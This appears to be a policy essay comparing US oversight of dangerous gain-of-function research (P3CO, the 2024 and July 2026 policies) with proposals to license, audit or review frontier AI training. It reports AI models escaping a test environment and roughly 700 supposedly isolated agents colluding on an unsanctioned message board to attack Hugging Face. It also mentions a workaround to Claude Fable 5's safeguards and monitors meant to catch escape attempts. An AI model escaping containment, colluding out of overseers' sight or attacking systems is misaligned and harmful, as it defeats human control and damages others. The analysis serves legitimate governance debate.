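*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *PLOS Computational Biology*, develops the idea in more detail. It covers models that can work with large amounts of biological data such as genetic sequences. For each category of dual-use research that scientists and officials have already worked out for laboratories, it gives an example of a matching AI capability. It matches the category for germs that evade immunity, for instance, with the ability to design viral variants that do so. When the paper was written, this was the only capability among its examples that researchers had fully achieved and validated.

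They advise developers to test for capabilities instead of checking whether a model knows about particular germs. Lists of germs are easy to follow, but they miss new threats and can give false reassurance. In 2016, the board reached a similar conclusion about experiments. Testing should start with the worst outcomes, such as a human pandemic, because testing for every possible misuse would take too much effort.

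In their method, experts turn each broad capability into a test suited to the type of model, since questions written for a chatbot won't work on a model that only produces genetic sequences. Before running the tests, the experts decide what result would be unacceptable and what the developer must do if it occurs. The developer might have to restrict access, remove dangerous knowledge from the model or submit the model to a government assessment of risks and benefits. Developers would announce these requirements before training.

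Testing a model can be dangerous. To confirm that it has designed a working virus, someone may have to make the virus, and the safety test then becomes the kind of experiment that the DURC rules exist to control. The US government has asked for harmless substitute tests, but a good substitute has to predict accurately whether a model has the dangerous ability.

Pannu and colleagues propose a way to test models, not a national board, and they limit it to biology. An expert board could write similar categories for other fields, such as cyberattacks. But the original definition of DURC concerns misuse "by others", which doesn't fit an AI system that causes harm without a malicious user. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, no outside attacker had misapplied OpenAI's research. A board for frontier AI would need a separate category for what models might do on their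 own.

### When the board would see a model

The closest AI equivalent of the finished H5N1 manuscripts is a fully trained model that its developer has not yet released. At that point a board could examine test results and advise the company to release the model, limit it or hold it back.

Limiting access to an AI model would be easier than it was in the 2012 flu case, when the board had no practical way to share sensitive details with only some people. An AI company can let customers use a model over the internet while keeping its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own computers, and it can give trusted researchers wider access. But if it publishes the weights, it can't reliably take them back.

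In another respect, waiting until training ends is riskier for AI. The flu manuscripts could do harm only if someone read them and did difficult laboratory work. A trained model can act as soon as its developer connects it to tools, even during testing, as OpenAI's models did. Thieves could also steal the weights before any board had met.

The board concluded from H5N1 that review should start earlier, but that requires predicting an experiment's results. Some biologists objected to rules based on what researchers can "reasonably anticipate", arguing that nobody would need an experiment if its result were known. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to find out whether it should have gone ahead. His reply applies well to an experiment that deliberately gives a model a dangerous ability, because the team has already said what it hopes to produce. It is less helpful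 for a general training run, because the developer can't list the model's new abilities beforehand.

One solution is to set conditions that apply during the work. NIH did this with the coronavirus research in Wuhan. If an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original strain, the researchers had to stop and report it. An AI developer could similarly test a model at set points during training and pause if it exceeded a threshold. A board could set the thresholds in advance, but someone else would have to run the tests and make the company stop.

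## The case for reviewing defined dangerous experiments one by one, as under P3CO

Most biology experiments could not start a pandemic. Under case-by-case review, a government leaves those alone and defines the few that could cause a catastrophe. A panel examines each of these before the government funds it. The dispute over the H5N1 papers had persuaded members of the NSABB that review should come before the work begins, and P3CO put that idea into practice.

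The main attraction is that reviewers spend their time on the dangerous experiments. A panel that sees a few proposals a year can study each one closely while other researchers carry on working. Its requests for changes also have more effect before the project is funded, when the design is still easy to alter and the funder has the most influence.

Review can also deal with a scientific disagreement one experiment at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service, some scientists argue that only gain-of-function research can prove conclusively that a wild virus could evolve to cause a pandemic. Others would instead use weakened viruses, or animals altered to develop the human disease. Each side may be right about different experiments, in which case a total ban would stop some worthwhile work and general permission would allow some needless risk.

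The case for reviewing dangerous experiments one by one depends on how they are defined. A broad definition includes harmless research and a narrow one misses dangerous research, and scientists may interpret either one to exempt their own projects. US officials have defined the research that needs review at least four times since 2014, differently each time.

### The 2014 pause

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Tests on natural strains could continue unless researchers expected the tests to have either effect.

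The rule was short, but somebody had to decide which projects it covered. NIH's infectious disease institute sent letters to 14 institutions about work it thought fell under the pause. An informal group of NIH scientists advised on which proposals the pause covered, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that has campaigned on the issue.

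NIH's decision to leave the Wuhan coronavirus study outside the pause shows how hard such decisions could be. Its defenders argue that the hybrid viruses had gained nothing, because the original virus could already infect human cells. But U.S. Right to Know reports that some hybrids made at the Wuhan laboratory later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice that carried human genes. A rule based on what researchers "reasonably expect" can let a project through on an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong.

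### How P3CO worked

The January 2017 White House guidance described the kind of review a department needed before it could fund such work again. HHS published its own framework in December 2017, and NIH then lifted the pause.

Under the HHS framework, which kept the NSABB's two tests, a potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. Such a pathogen counted as "enhanced" if it resulted from an increase in a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. The framework also did not cover a highly contagious pathogen that made few people seriously ill, because it would fail the virulence test.

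A proposal went through four steps:

1. Scientists judged its merit, as they would for any grant.
2. Staff at the funding agency, usually NIH, decided whether they could reasonably expect the project to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, they referred it to HHS.
3. An HHS committee, with experts in fields such as biosafety, security, law and ethics, reviewed the proposal and advised the agency whether to fund it, fund it with changes or turn it down.
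4. The agency made the final decision and wrote any safety conditions into the grant.

The committee used eight criteria, which closely followed the NSABB's 2016 list. Among other things, the potential benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer method that was equally effective.

These criteria did not rule out any experiment as too dangerous to consider. A team could propose to make a pandemic virus and receive funding if the committee and the agency found the benefits large enough and the alternatives poor enough.

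The second step was the weak point, because the committee could judge only what the funder sent it. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, complains that the committee saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Supporters of the existing rules concluded from the same small number that few projects were dangerous enough to need more oversight. The number alone doesn't show whether little dangerous research existed or agencies failed to refer it.

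### The 2024 policy and the order that halted it

In May 2024 the White House published a policy to replace P3CO and the rules on dual use research of concern. It divided research that needed extra oversight into two categories.

Category 1 was dual use research of concern. The 2012 policy had covered only 15 germs and toxins, but the new category included everything on the select-agent list. The research institution and the funding agency would share oversight of this work.

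Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and added a review by the department above the funding agency. Its definition was wider than P3CO's in two ways. A pathogen no longer had to be highly virulent, only likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease. The policy also covered experiments that helped a pathogen evade people's existing immunity, if the result might seriously threaten public health, hospital capacity or national security. Reason criticised the policy because funding agencies would still decide which proposals went to the department.

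The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

In a 2025 notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH defined the work it was suspending as research that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin better able to cause disease or more transmissible. NIH would end support for such projects in countries "of concern" or without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. It also told grant holders to check their ongoing research.

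It was much less clear how a suspended project could restart. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted in July that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. OSTP's 120-day deadline for a replacement passed in early September 2025, but the replacement was not issued until 20 July 2026. For more than a year, researchers faced a broad suspension with no settled national procedure for deciding which experiments deserved an exception.

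### The July 2026 policy

According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that the new policy is based partly on the principle that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". The policy therefore bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) and requires review of research that might turn into it.

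Both categories use the same seven outcomes, which largely resemble the Fink report's list from 2004. They are:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
- making the agent resist useful treatments or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
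- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent.

An experiment falls under the policy only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. government's examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses for an important farm product. Information that others could misuse may also count.

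The two categories differ in how likely the outcome is. Research is DGOF if it seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, and it is "potential DGOF" if it could potentially lead to one. The policy's glossary defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

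#### Attestations and local review

Before applying for federal money, every principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) must now declare in writing whether the proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF. The institution must confirm this declaration, known as an attestation, and one of its officials must certify under penalty of law that applications are accurate.

If the proposal may fall into either category, the investigator and an institutional review entity (IRE) write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The IRE is a local committee of at least five people who know enough life science to judge the research and must have no conflicts of interest with it. If an agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and the IRE add a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The agency must check the attestations itself and identify any risky proposals that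 the researcher and institution missed.

These duties continue after the grant begins. Researchers who find that their work may have become DGOF must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report unexpected DGOF can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties give researchers a strong reason to check their work carefully, but they may also deter cautious scientists from legitimate research that comes close to the definition of DGOF.

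#### The independent third-party review body

Under the policy, federal agencies must set up a single independent third-party review body (ITPRB) for all potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) proposals they are considering funding. Its members must have expertise in fields ranging from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The policy does not specify how independent the body will be of the agencies that create it.

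The ITPRB should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the papers, "to the extent practicable". Agency heads can ask for a faster review, of no more than 30 days, if the research's benefits appear to exceed its risks and it either responds directly to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security.

An agency must go through the ITPRB before funding potential DGOF research, but the policy does not require the agency to follow the ITPRB's recommendation.

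The ITPRB also has a different job from the P3CO committee, which judged whether making a dangerous pathogen was worthwhile. Under the 2026 policy, the risk mitigation plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF takes place, and the ITPRB mainly checks whether the plan achieves this. The policy is less clear about benefits. Its opening section describes some research as unacceptable "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the DGOF definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. An agency could therefore struggle to decide whether a very promising vaccine study is exempt from the ban.

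The policy improves on P3CO at the referral step. Agencies must send the ITPRB the attestations on potential DGOF proposals, including the negative ones, in which researchers say their work does not qualify. The ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. P3CO had no comparable check on proposals the funder decided not to refer. But the audits are optional, so the ITPRB could comply without conducting any.

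#### Computational work

Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Scientists may build and use software that designs new biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the resulting agent in a DGOF or potential DGOF project. The ITPRB therefore has no general authority to review AI training, even for a model that designs viruses. OSTP must also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

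### A flu proposal under both procedures

Suppose a university team asks NIH to fund work altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spreads through the air between ferrets. The team hopes to learn which mutations to watch for in wild birds. H5N1 is often fatal in people, and the experiment would deliberately make it more transmissible.

| Stage | 2017 procedure | July 2026 procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Applies for the grant and explains the aim | Must declare that the project is DGOF, so an honest declaration stops it |
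| Institution | Carries out its usual safety checks | Must catch a false or mistaken declaration |
| Funding agency | Refers the project to HHS; if staff fail to do so, it avoids the special review | Must refuse the project if the researcher and institution missed the problem |
| National reviewer | Applies the eight criteria and can advise against funding | Should not receive a project that is plainly DGOF, but might find a false declaration in an audit |
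| Final decision | NIH can fund it, require changes or refuse | No federal agency may fund it |

Under the 2017 procedure, the HHS committee's review was the first stage with a serious chance of refusal. Its members would have had to weigh the value of knowing the mutations early against the risk of an escape. They would also have asked about alternatives. Critics of gain-of-function work suggest faster vaccine manufacturing or vaccines that protect against many strains, and these might bring the same public health benefit without a new virus. Supporters reply that viruses keep mutating, and that scientists who know what to expect can prepare treatments in advance. The committee could have accepted either argument.

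In 2026 that debate never takes place, because the experiment is banned: the team "seeks" greater transmissibility, and the result could clearly harm society. An expedited review would speed up the ITPRB's work but wouldn't lift the ban.

Now suppose the team drops the plan to alter the virus and instead collects natural H5N1 strains to test whether any already spread between ferrets. Under the 2017 procedure, the strains would not count as enhanced, and NIH would refer the project only if its staff expected the virus to become more dangerous during the tests.

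Under the 2026 policy, the project would be potential DGOF if experts saw a non-trivial chance that the virus would adapt as it passed from one ferret to the next. The local committee would then help write a plan, which might include genetic sequencing after each round of infection and a rule for when to stop. The ITPRB would review the plan, and NIH would decide whether to fund the project. If experts thought the chance of adaptation was substantial, however, the ban would apply even though nobody intended to create a more transmissible virus.

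The team could also use a computer model to predict the mutations. That work would not need ITPRB review unless the team planned to build viruses with those mutations.

### Whether the new wording is too vague

The ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, complained that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that shutting down that research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

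In its summary of the policy, the U.S. government, by contrast, calls it "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The government adds that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

With a single standard, researchers no longer have to work out which of several overlapping policies applies to them, but it doesn't define how likely a bad outcome has to be. "Substantial risk" leads to a ban and "non-trivial likelihood" leads to review, and the policy gives no numbers or worked examples to separate them. Two careful reviewers could put the ferret study of natural strains in different categories.

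Some of this vagueness comes from the policy's sensible shift from listing germs to judging the risk an experiment poses, which the NSABB had recommended for pandemic pathogens in 2016. P3CO's definition also had no list, and it drew complaints too, as U.S. Right to Know reported in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

The ASM's criticism matters more under the new policy because a vague definition is easier to defend when it only triggers a review. If NIH staff read P3CO's definition too broadly and referred a harmless project, the committee could still approve it. Under the new policy, a harmless project can't get federal money if staff read the DGOF definition too broadly.

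### Whether the new system is running

Agency guidance could settle many borderline cases, but the policy gives two deadlines for it. The opening section gives departments and agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue implementation guidance. A later section gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. The two deadlines may refer to different documents, though the policy uses the same term for both. NIH has adopted the shorter deadline in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

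The agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the ITPRB, but it is unclear whether they met that deadline. The NIH guidance, due within 120 days, had apparently not appeared by mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist and included no NIH guidance for it. Its newest entry was dated 16 November, one day before the guidance was due, so the list doesn't prove that NIH was late.

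The delay prolongs the 2025 suspension, which stays in force until the agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists. NIH has said that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous will remain paused until then. Some of them might pass review easily, but no one can review them yet. A government that wanted case-by-case review of dangerous AI experiments could avoid this by appointing reviewers and publishing worked examples before any restriction took effect.

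## The case for a statutory board that licenses frontier training

A review body built on any of the three biological models would have little power over a company that trains AI with its own money. Congress could close this gap by requiring a licence for every large training run, whoever pays for it, and creating a board that could refuse one. That would go further than the Risky Research Review Act, whose board would control only federal funding.

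The usual precedents for such a board come from aviation and medicine. An aircraft maker can't sell a new type of plane until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies it, and a drug company needs similar approval from the Food and Drug Administration. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for doing the same with AI, calls this "approval regulation", meaning that a firm may not sell a product, and sometimes may not develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of safety experiments.

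Review should start before training because a review timed for a product's release could easily come too late. By then, thieves may have copied the model, staff may have started using it inside the company, or it may have done harm in testing, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

A licensing law would also hold all companies to the same standard, whereas a company that stops on its own, as OpenAI did in August, gives its rivals time to catch up. The most capable models already cost over $100 million each to train in 2024, so the board would have few applicants and could study each project closely.

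Aviation's safety record is the most attractive evidence for this approach. *Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. But the FAA had decades of experience with aircraft, and Boeing still hid what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX. An AI board would start with much less knowledge, and its applicants would have the same temptation to hide safety problems.

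### The published proposals

People have used "licensing" for several arrangements. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, asked senators for a licensing regime that would guarantee security before companies deployed their models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would make developers' licences conditional on managing risks, testing models before deployment and reporting harmful incidents. These proposals would license companies or check models before deployment, rather than approve each training run.

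Hawley and Blumenthal have since moved on to a bill. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on it. The same week, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

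Two House proposals are further from licensing. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

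OpenAI also published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews provision by provision. Under the blueprint, a developer would have to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, evaluate a frontier model before its release. But CAISI couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's ability to keep up with new models.

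Eight days later Anthropic proposed testing like the FAA's, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. In October it circulated a draft bill with a narrower power. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if a judge agreed. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying Reuters, adds that no department could suspend a model's development or internal use on its own. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill from the summer.

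The strictest bill is the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, including any system able to destroy humanity or take control away from people. Developers of other advanced models would need authorisation from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing them and again before deploying them. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

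| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Stage of review | Power to refuse, and any recourse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | A developer's application for a licence | A new oversight body | Licence for the developer, with tests before deployment | Can withhold a licence | Framework, followed by a later bill |
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | Plan to train with more than 10²⁶ operations | Certification board in a new federal agency | Before, during and after training | Can refuse at each gate; the company may add evidence, change the model or change its planned use | Published proposal |
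| OpenAI blueprint (June 2026) | Frontier model, with the threshold left undefined | CAISI evaluates; the developer decides | Before release | None | Company proposal |
| Lieu bill (July 2026) | Certain emergencies | Department of Homeland Security | After the emergency arises | Can order a shutdown | Bill |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | "Advanced" AI, under a threshold the department's secretary can update | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before training and again before deployment | Can refuse permission or have a model disabled | In committee |
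| Anthropic draft (October 2026) | Imminent risk above the set levels of harm | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Can block, but only with the judge's approval | Draft circulating among lawmakers |

Only *Certified Safe* and the Ban Superintelligence Act would require permission before training. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes the bill as gaining momentum with an incoming Democratic majority in Congress, but says it is unclear whether more moderates will support it. President Trump, who could veto it, has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces".

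### From application to release in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, with a procedure taken mostly from the FAA. A project passes through five phases, and the company needs the agency's approval to move from one phase to the next.

The company first discusses its plans informally with the agency and reports how much computing power it intends to use. Projects above 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) need certification. The agency can also choose to review projects that are slightly below that level or have an unusual design.

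The company then applies for authorisation to train. Its application has five parts:

- the model's design, its training data and its planned uses
- a training timetable, with the exact amount of computing
- predictions of how well the model will perform at set points during training, with margins of error
- safety measures that could handle abilities somewhat beyond those predicted
- the data centres and their security against theft.

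A board of independent machine learning experts and agency officials checks the application and can inspect sites and demand any relevant information. It examines the predictions most closely, because they determine how much safety and security the run needs. The company can support them with "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, and with results from earlier models. If the board can't verify that the predictions are reasonable, it is unlikely to let training start.

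During training, the company tests saved versions of the model and compares the results with its predictions. If a result falls outside the margin of error, the company must revise its predictions for the rest of the run. If the revised predictions are of much greater abilities, it must also strengthen its safety and security. The board can stop a run in extreme cases, such as when a model a third of the way through training already matches the best in the world and is still expected to improve substantially. It can also stop a run if it would probably have refused permission had it seen the revised predictions at the start.

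These rules give companies a reason to forecast honestly, because a company risks a pause if it underestimates a model's abilities and has to pay for unnecessary security if it overestimates them. They also partly answer the objection that nobody can list a model's abilities before training it, since the board needs only a forecast and a rule for what happens when the forecast is wrong. However, scaling laws predict general performance better than sudden new abilities, so a run could stay within its margins while the model acquired a dangerous skill that nobody had tested for.

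While training continues, the agency and the company agree on what the model must achieve before release and how to test it. The company then runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones. If the model falls short, the company can offer more evidence, alter the model or choose a more limited use. The final certificate lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. Inspections continue after release, and the agency can fine the company or withdraw the certificate.

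Secret use inside the company would be especially hard to prevent. Engineers could copy a model as soon as a supervised training run ended and put it to work without certification. *Certified Safe* rates this among the most serious unsolved problems and recommends protecting whistleblowers, noting that an employee told regulators how Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests. It also accepts that a government might start by requiring approval before release, then require it before training as well once models become more attractive to thieves. This sequence would be easier to pass into law but would leave early training runs without review.

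### Safety cases and who would judge them

In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier reinforcement learning continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers already write them for aircraft, submarines and railways. They often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

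For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't escape and cause damage during the next stage. The smaller claims could be that it has no route to the internet, that monitors would detect an attempt to find one, and that staff could stop the run in time. Before the October restart, OpenAI had its own agents attack its repaired defences, and tests of this kind would provide evidence for these claims.

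OpenAI's position does not specify whether the company, an assessor the company pays, or a public body decides if the argument is good enough. OpenAI made the decision itself when it restarted training on 1 October. A safety-case rule modelled on its June blueprint would let a company proceed even if evaluators had found its argument unconvincing. Under *Certified Safe*, the company would write the case and the board would judge it. A safety case can therefore be part of a licensing system, but requiring one does not by itself give anyone outside the company the power to refuse permission.

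Even a board with that power would struggle to decide what counts as acceptably safe. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a figure like that for a training run, because there is no long record of similar accidents. Khan points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. A board could instead require companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but it would then rely heavily on its members' judgment.

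### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models out of use without any standing procedure for reviewing them. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public release. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both.

The department relied on its power to control exports. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), citing an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. The order required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic suspended access, even for its own foreign employees. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude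 Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), both models went offline for users worldwide.

The evidence was a reported way around Fable's safeguards, which the government said a trusted partner had found. CNN identified the partner as Amazon. *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the security concern from the start. The company maintained that the order rested on a misunderstanding, and its executives went to Washington to negotiate. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal.

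Supporters of licensing can point out that the government was already approving models, but under a law written for another purpose. Export controls cover foreign access, not the safety of a training run, and they would not stop a run whose staff were all American. A licensing law could also set out in advance what evidence justifies a suspension, how long a review may take and who hears the company's objections. Anthropic had particular reason to want an independent decision-maker, because it was also suing the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

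The episode can also make people wary of giving officials more power. The shutdown was costly for Anthropic, and critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". A badly run licensing board could cause similar delays more often. The Fable case is therefore a stronger argument for a clear procedure than for wider powers.

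### Whether licensing would protect the largest companies

Approval systems can favour established firms, which have lawyers, experience and often a good relationship with the regulator. These firms may also lobby for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, which is a reason to take this worry seriously, though it doesn't show that licensing is a bad idea.

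*Certified Safe* replies that small firms would be easy to protect, since the rules would apply only to huge projects, which they rarely attempt, and the government could subsidise newcomers with fees from larger companies. Khan is less confident about the similar promise in OpenAI's blueprint, because a new company would face the full cost of evaluations and audits just as it tried to reach the frontier. Whether small companies are protected depends on who pays and where the threshold is set, and a fixed threshold would affect more of them every year.

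### Thresholds that go out of date

When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, no model was known to have crossed its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But according to estimates it cites, developers' improvements halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and the computing that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, the first trend divides the cost by 64 and the second by four, for a combined factor of 256. A model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would then cost about $600,000 in 2028. The published forecast that *Certified Safe* uses is close to this, at $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

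The board would be under pressure to lower its computing threshold to catch dangerous models trained with less computing power, and to raise it to avoid reviewing thousands of ordinary projects. A threshold based on abilities would follow the danger more closely, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained.

The best reply is to use both kinds. Planned computing would determine which projects have to apply, and tests during training would determine how strict the supervision should be. *Certified Safe* also suggests creating several tiers, so that smaller projects would only have to report, and letting the agency move the threshold. The News International reports that the Ban Superintelligence Act would give the secretary of the new department exclusive authority to move the threshold. Giving one official that much freedom allows quick changes but makes it harder for companies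 to plan. Khan notes that federal agencies normally have to consult the public before changing binding rules, which would protect companies from arbitrary changes but slow the board down.

No computing threshold would catch most dangerous experiments, so a licensing board would need a separate rule for those.

### Power that only Congress can give

No federal agency now has clear authority to license training runs. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from a 2023 executive order that only required companies to report their largest projects, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Opponents can fairly say that a president or an agency shouldn't invent that power from laws meant for something else.

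Supporters agree, which is why they want a statute. They face a political difficulty because most current proposals do not require approval before training. A licensing requirement would also apply only to training within the law's jurisdiction, so companies might move some of it abroad.

The order in which Congress acts would also matter. Khan warns that if lawmakers cancel state AI laws before federal evaluators have working methods, neither system will protect the public in the meantime. Licensing could also start too early. If companies needed permission before the board had staff and standards, the board would have to approve large training runs without a proper check or hold them all up, as happened with gain-of-function research. Congress could reduce this risk by having the board observe a few training runs, with the companies' cooperation, before its power to refuse licenses took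 effect.

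## The case for audits and incident investigation instead of prior approval

Someone can believe that frontier AI is dangerous and still oppose a licensing board. On this view, companies should be free to start training without permission, but the law should require them to test their models, publish the results, report accidents and let outsiders inspect their work. The government would punish companies that broke these rules.

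### Why not ask permission first

OpenAI holds a version of this position, and its June 2026 blueprint would give CAISI no power to block a release. The company prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". OpenAI would be one of the first companies to face such a gatekeeper, so it has a stake in the question. But Khan, who criticises much of the blueprint, agrees that it is legitimate to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

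One objection to prior approval is that a board has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much a reviewer could miss. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated afterwards and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A committee reviewing the test plan in June would presumably have read that the agents were isolated, whereas METR could examine what had happened.

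Another objection is that a company waiting for a board's approval may lose ground to rivals that don't need it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for RAND, warn that strict security rules could slow even rich developers and help competitors in countries such as China. Since a licensing law would bind every American developer, the argument is mainly about foreign rivals, and its strength depends on how long a review takes. The long suspension of gain-of-function funding gives opponents some reason to expect long delays.

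Opponents can also argue that governments don't yet know enough to decide what to forbid. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell the government about current and planned training runs, test results and safety incidents, including near misses. Officials could then write rules based on how models fail in practice. The proposal doesn't rule out licensing, but it suggests a reason to collect evidence before creating a board.

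### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone furthest in writing this approach into law. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a first, with no equivalent in California or New York law.

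Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law covers catastrophic risks, in which a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

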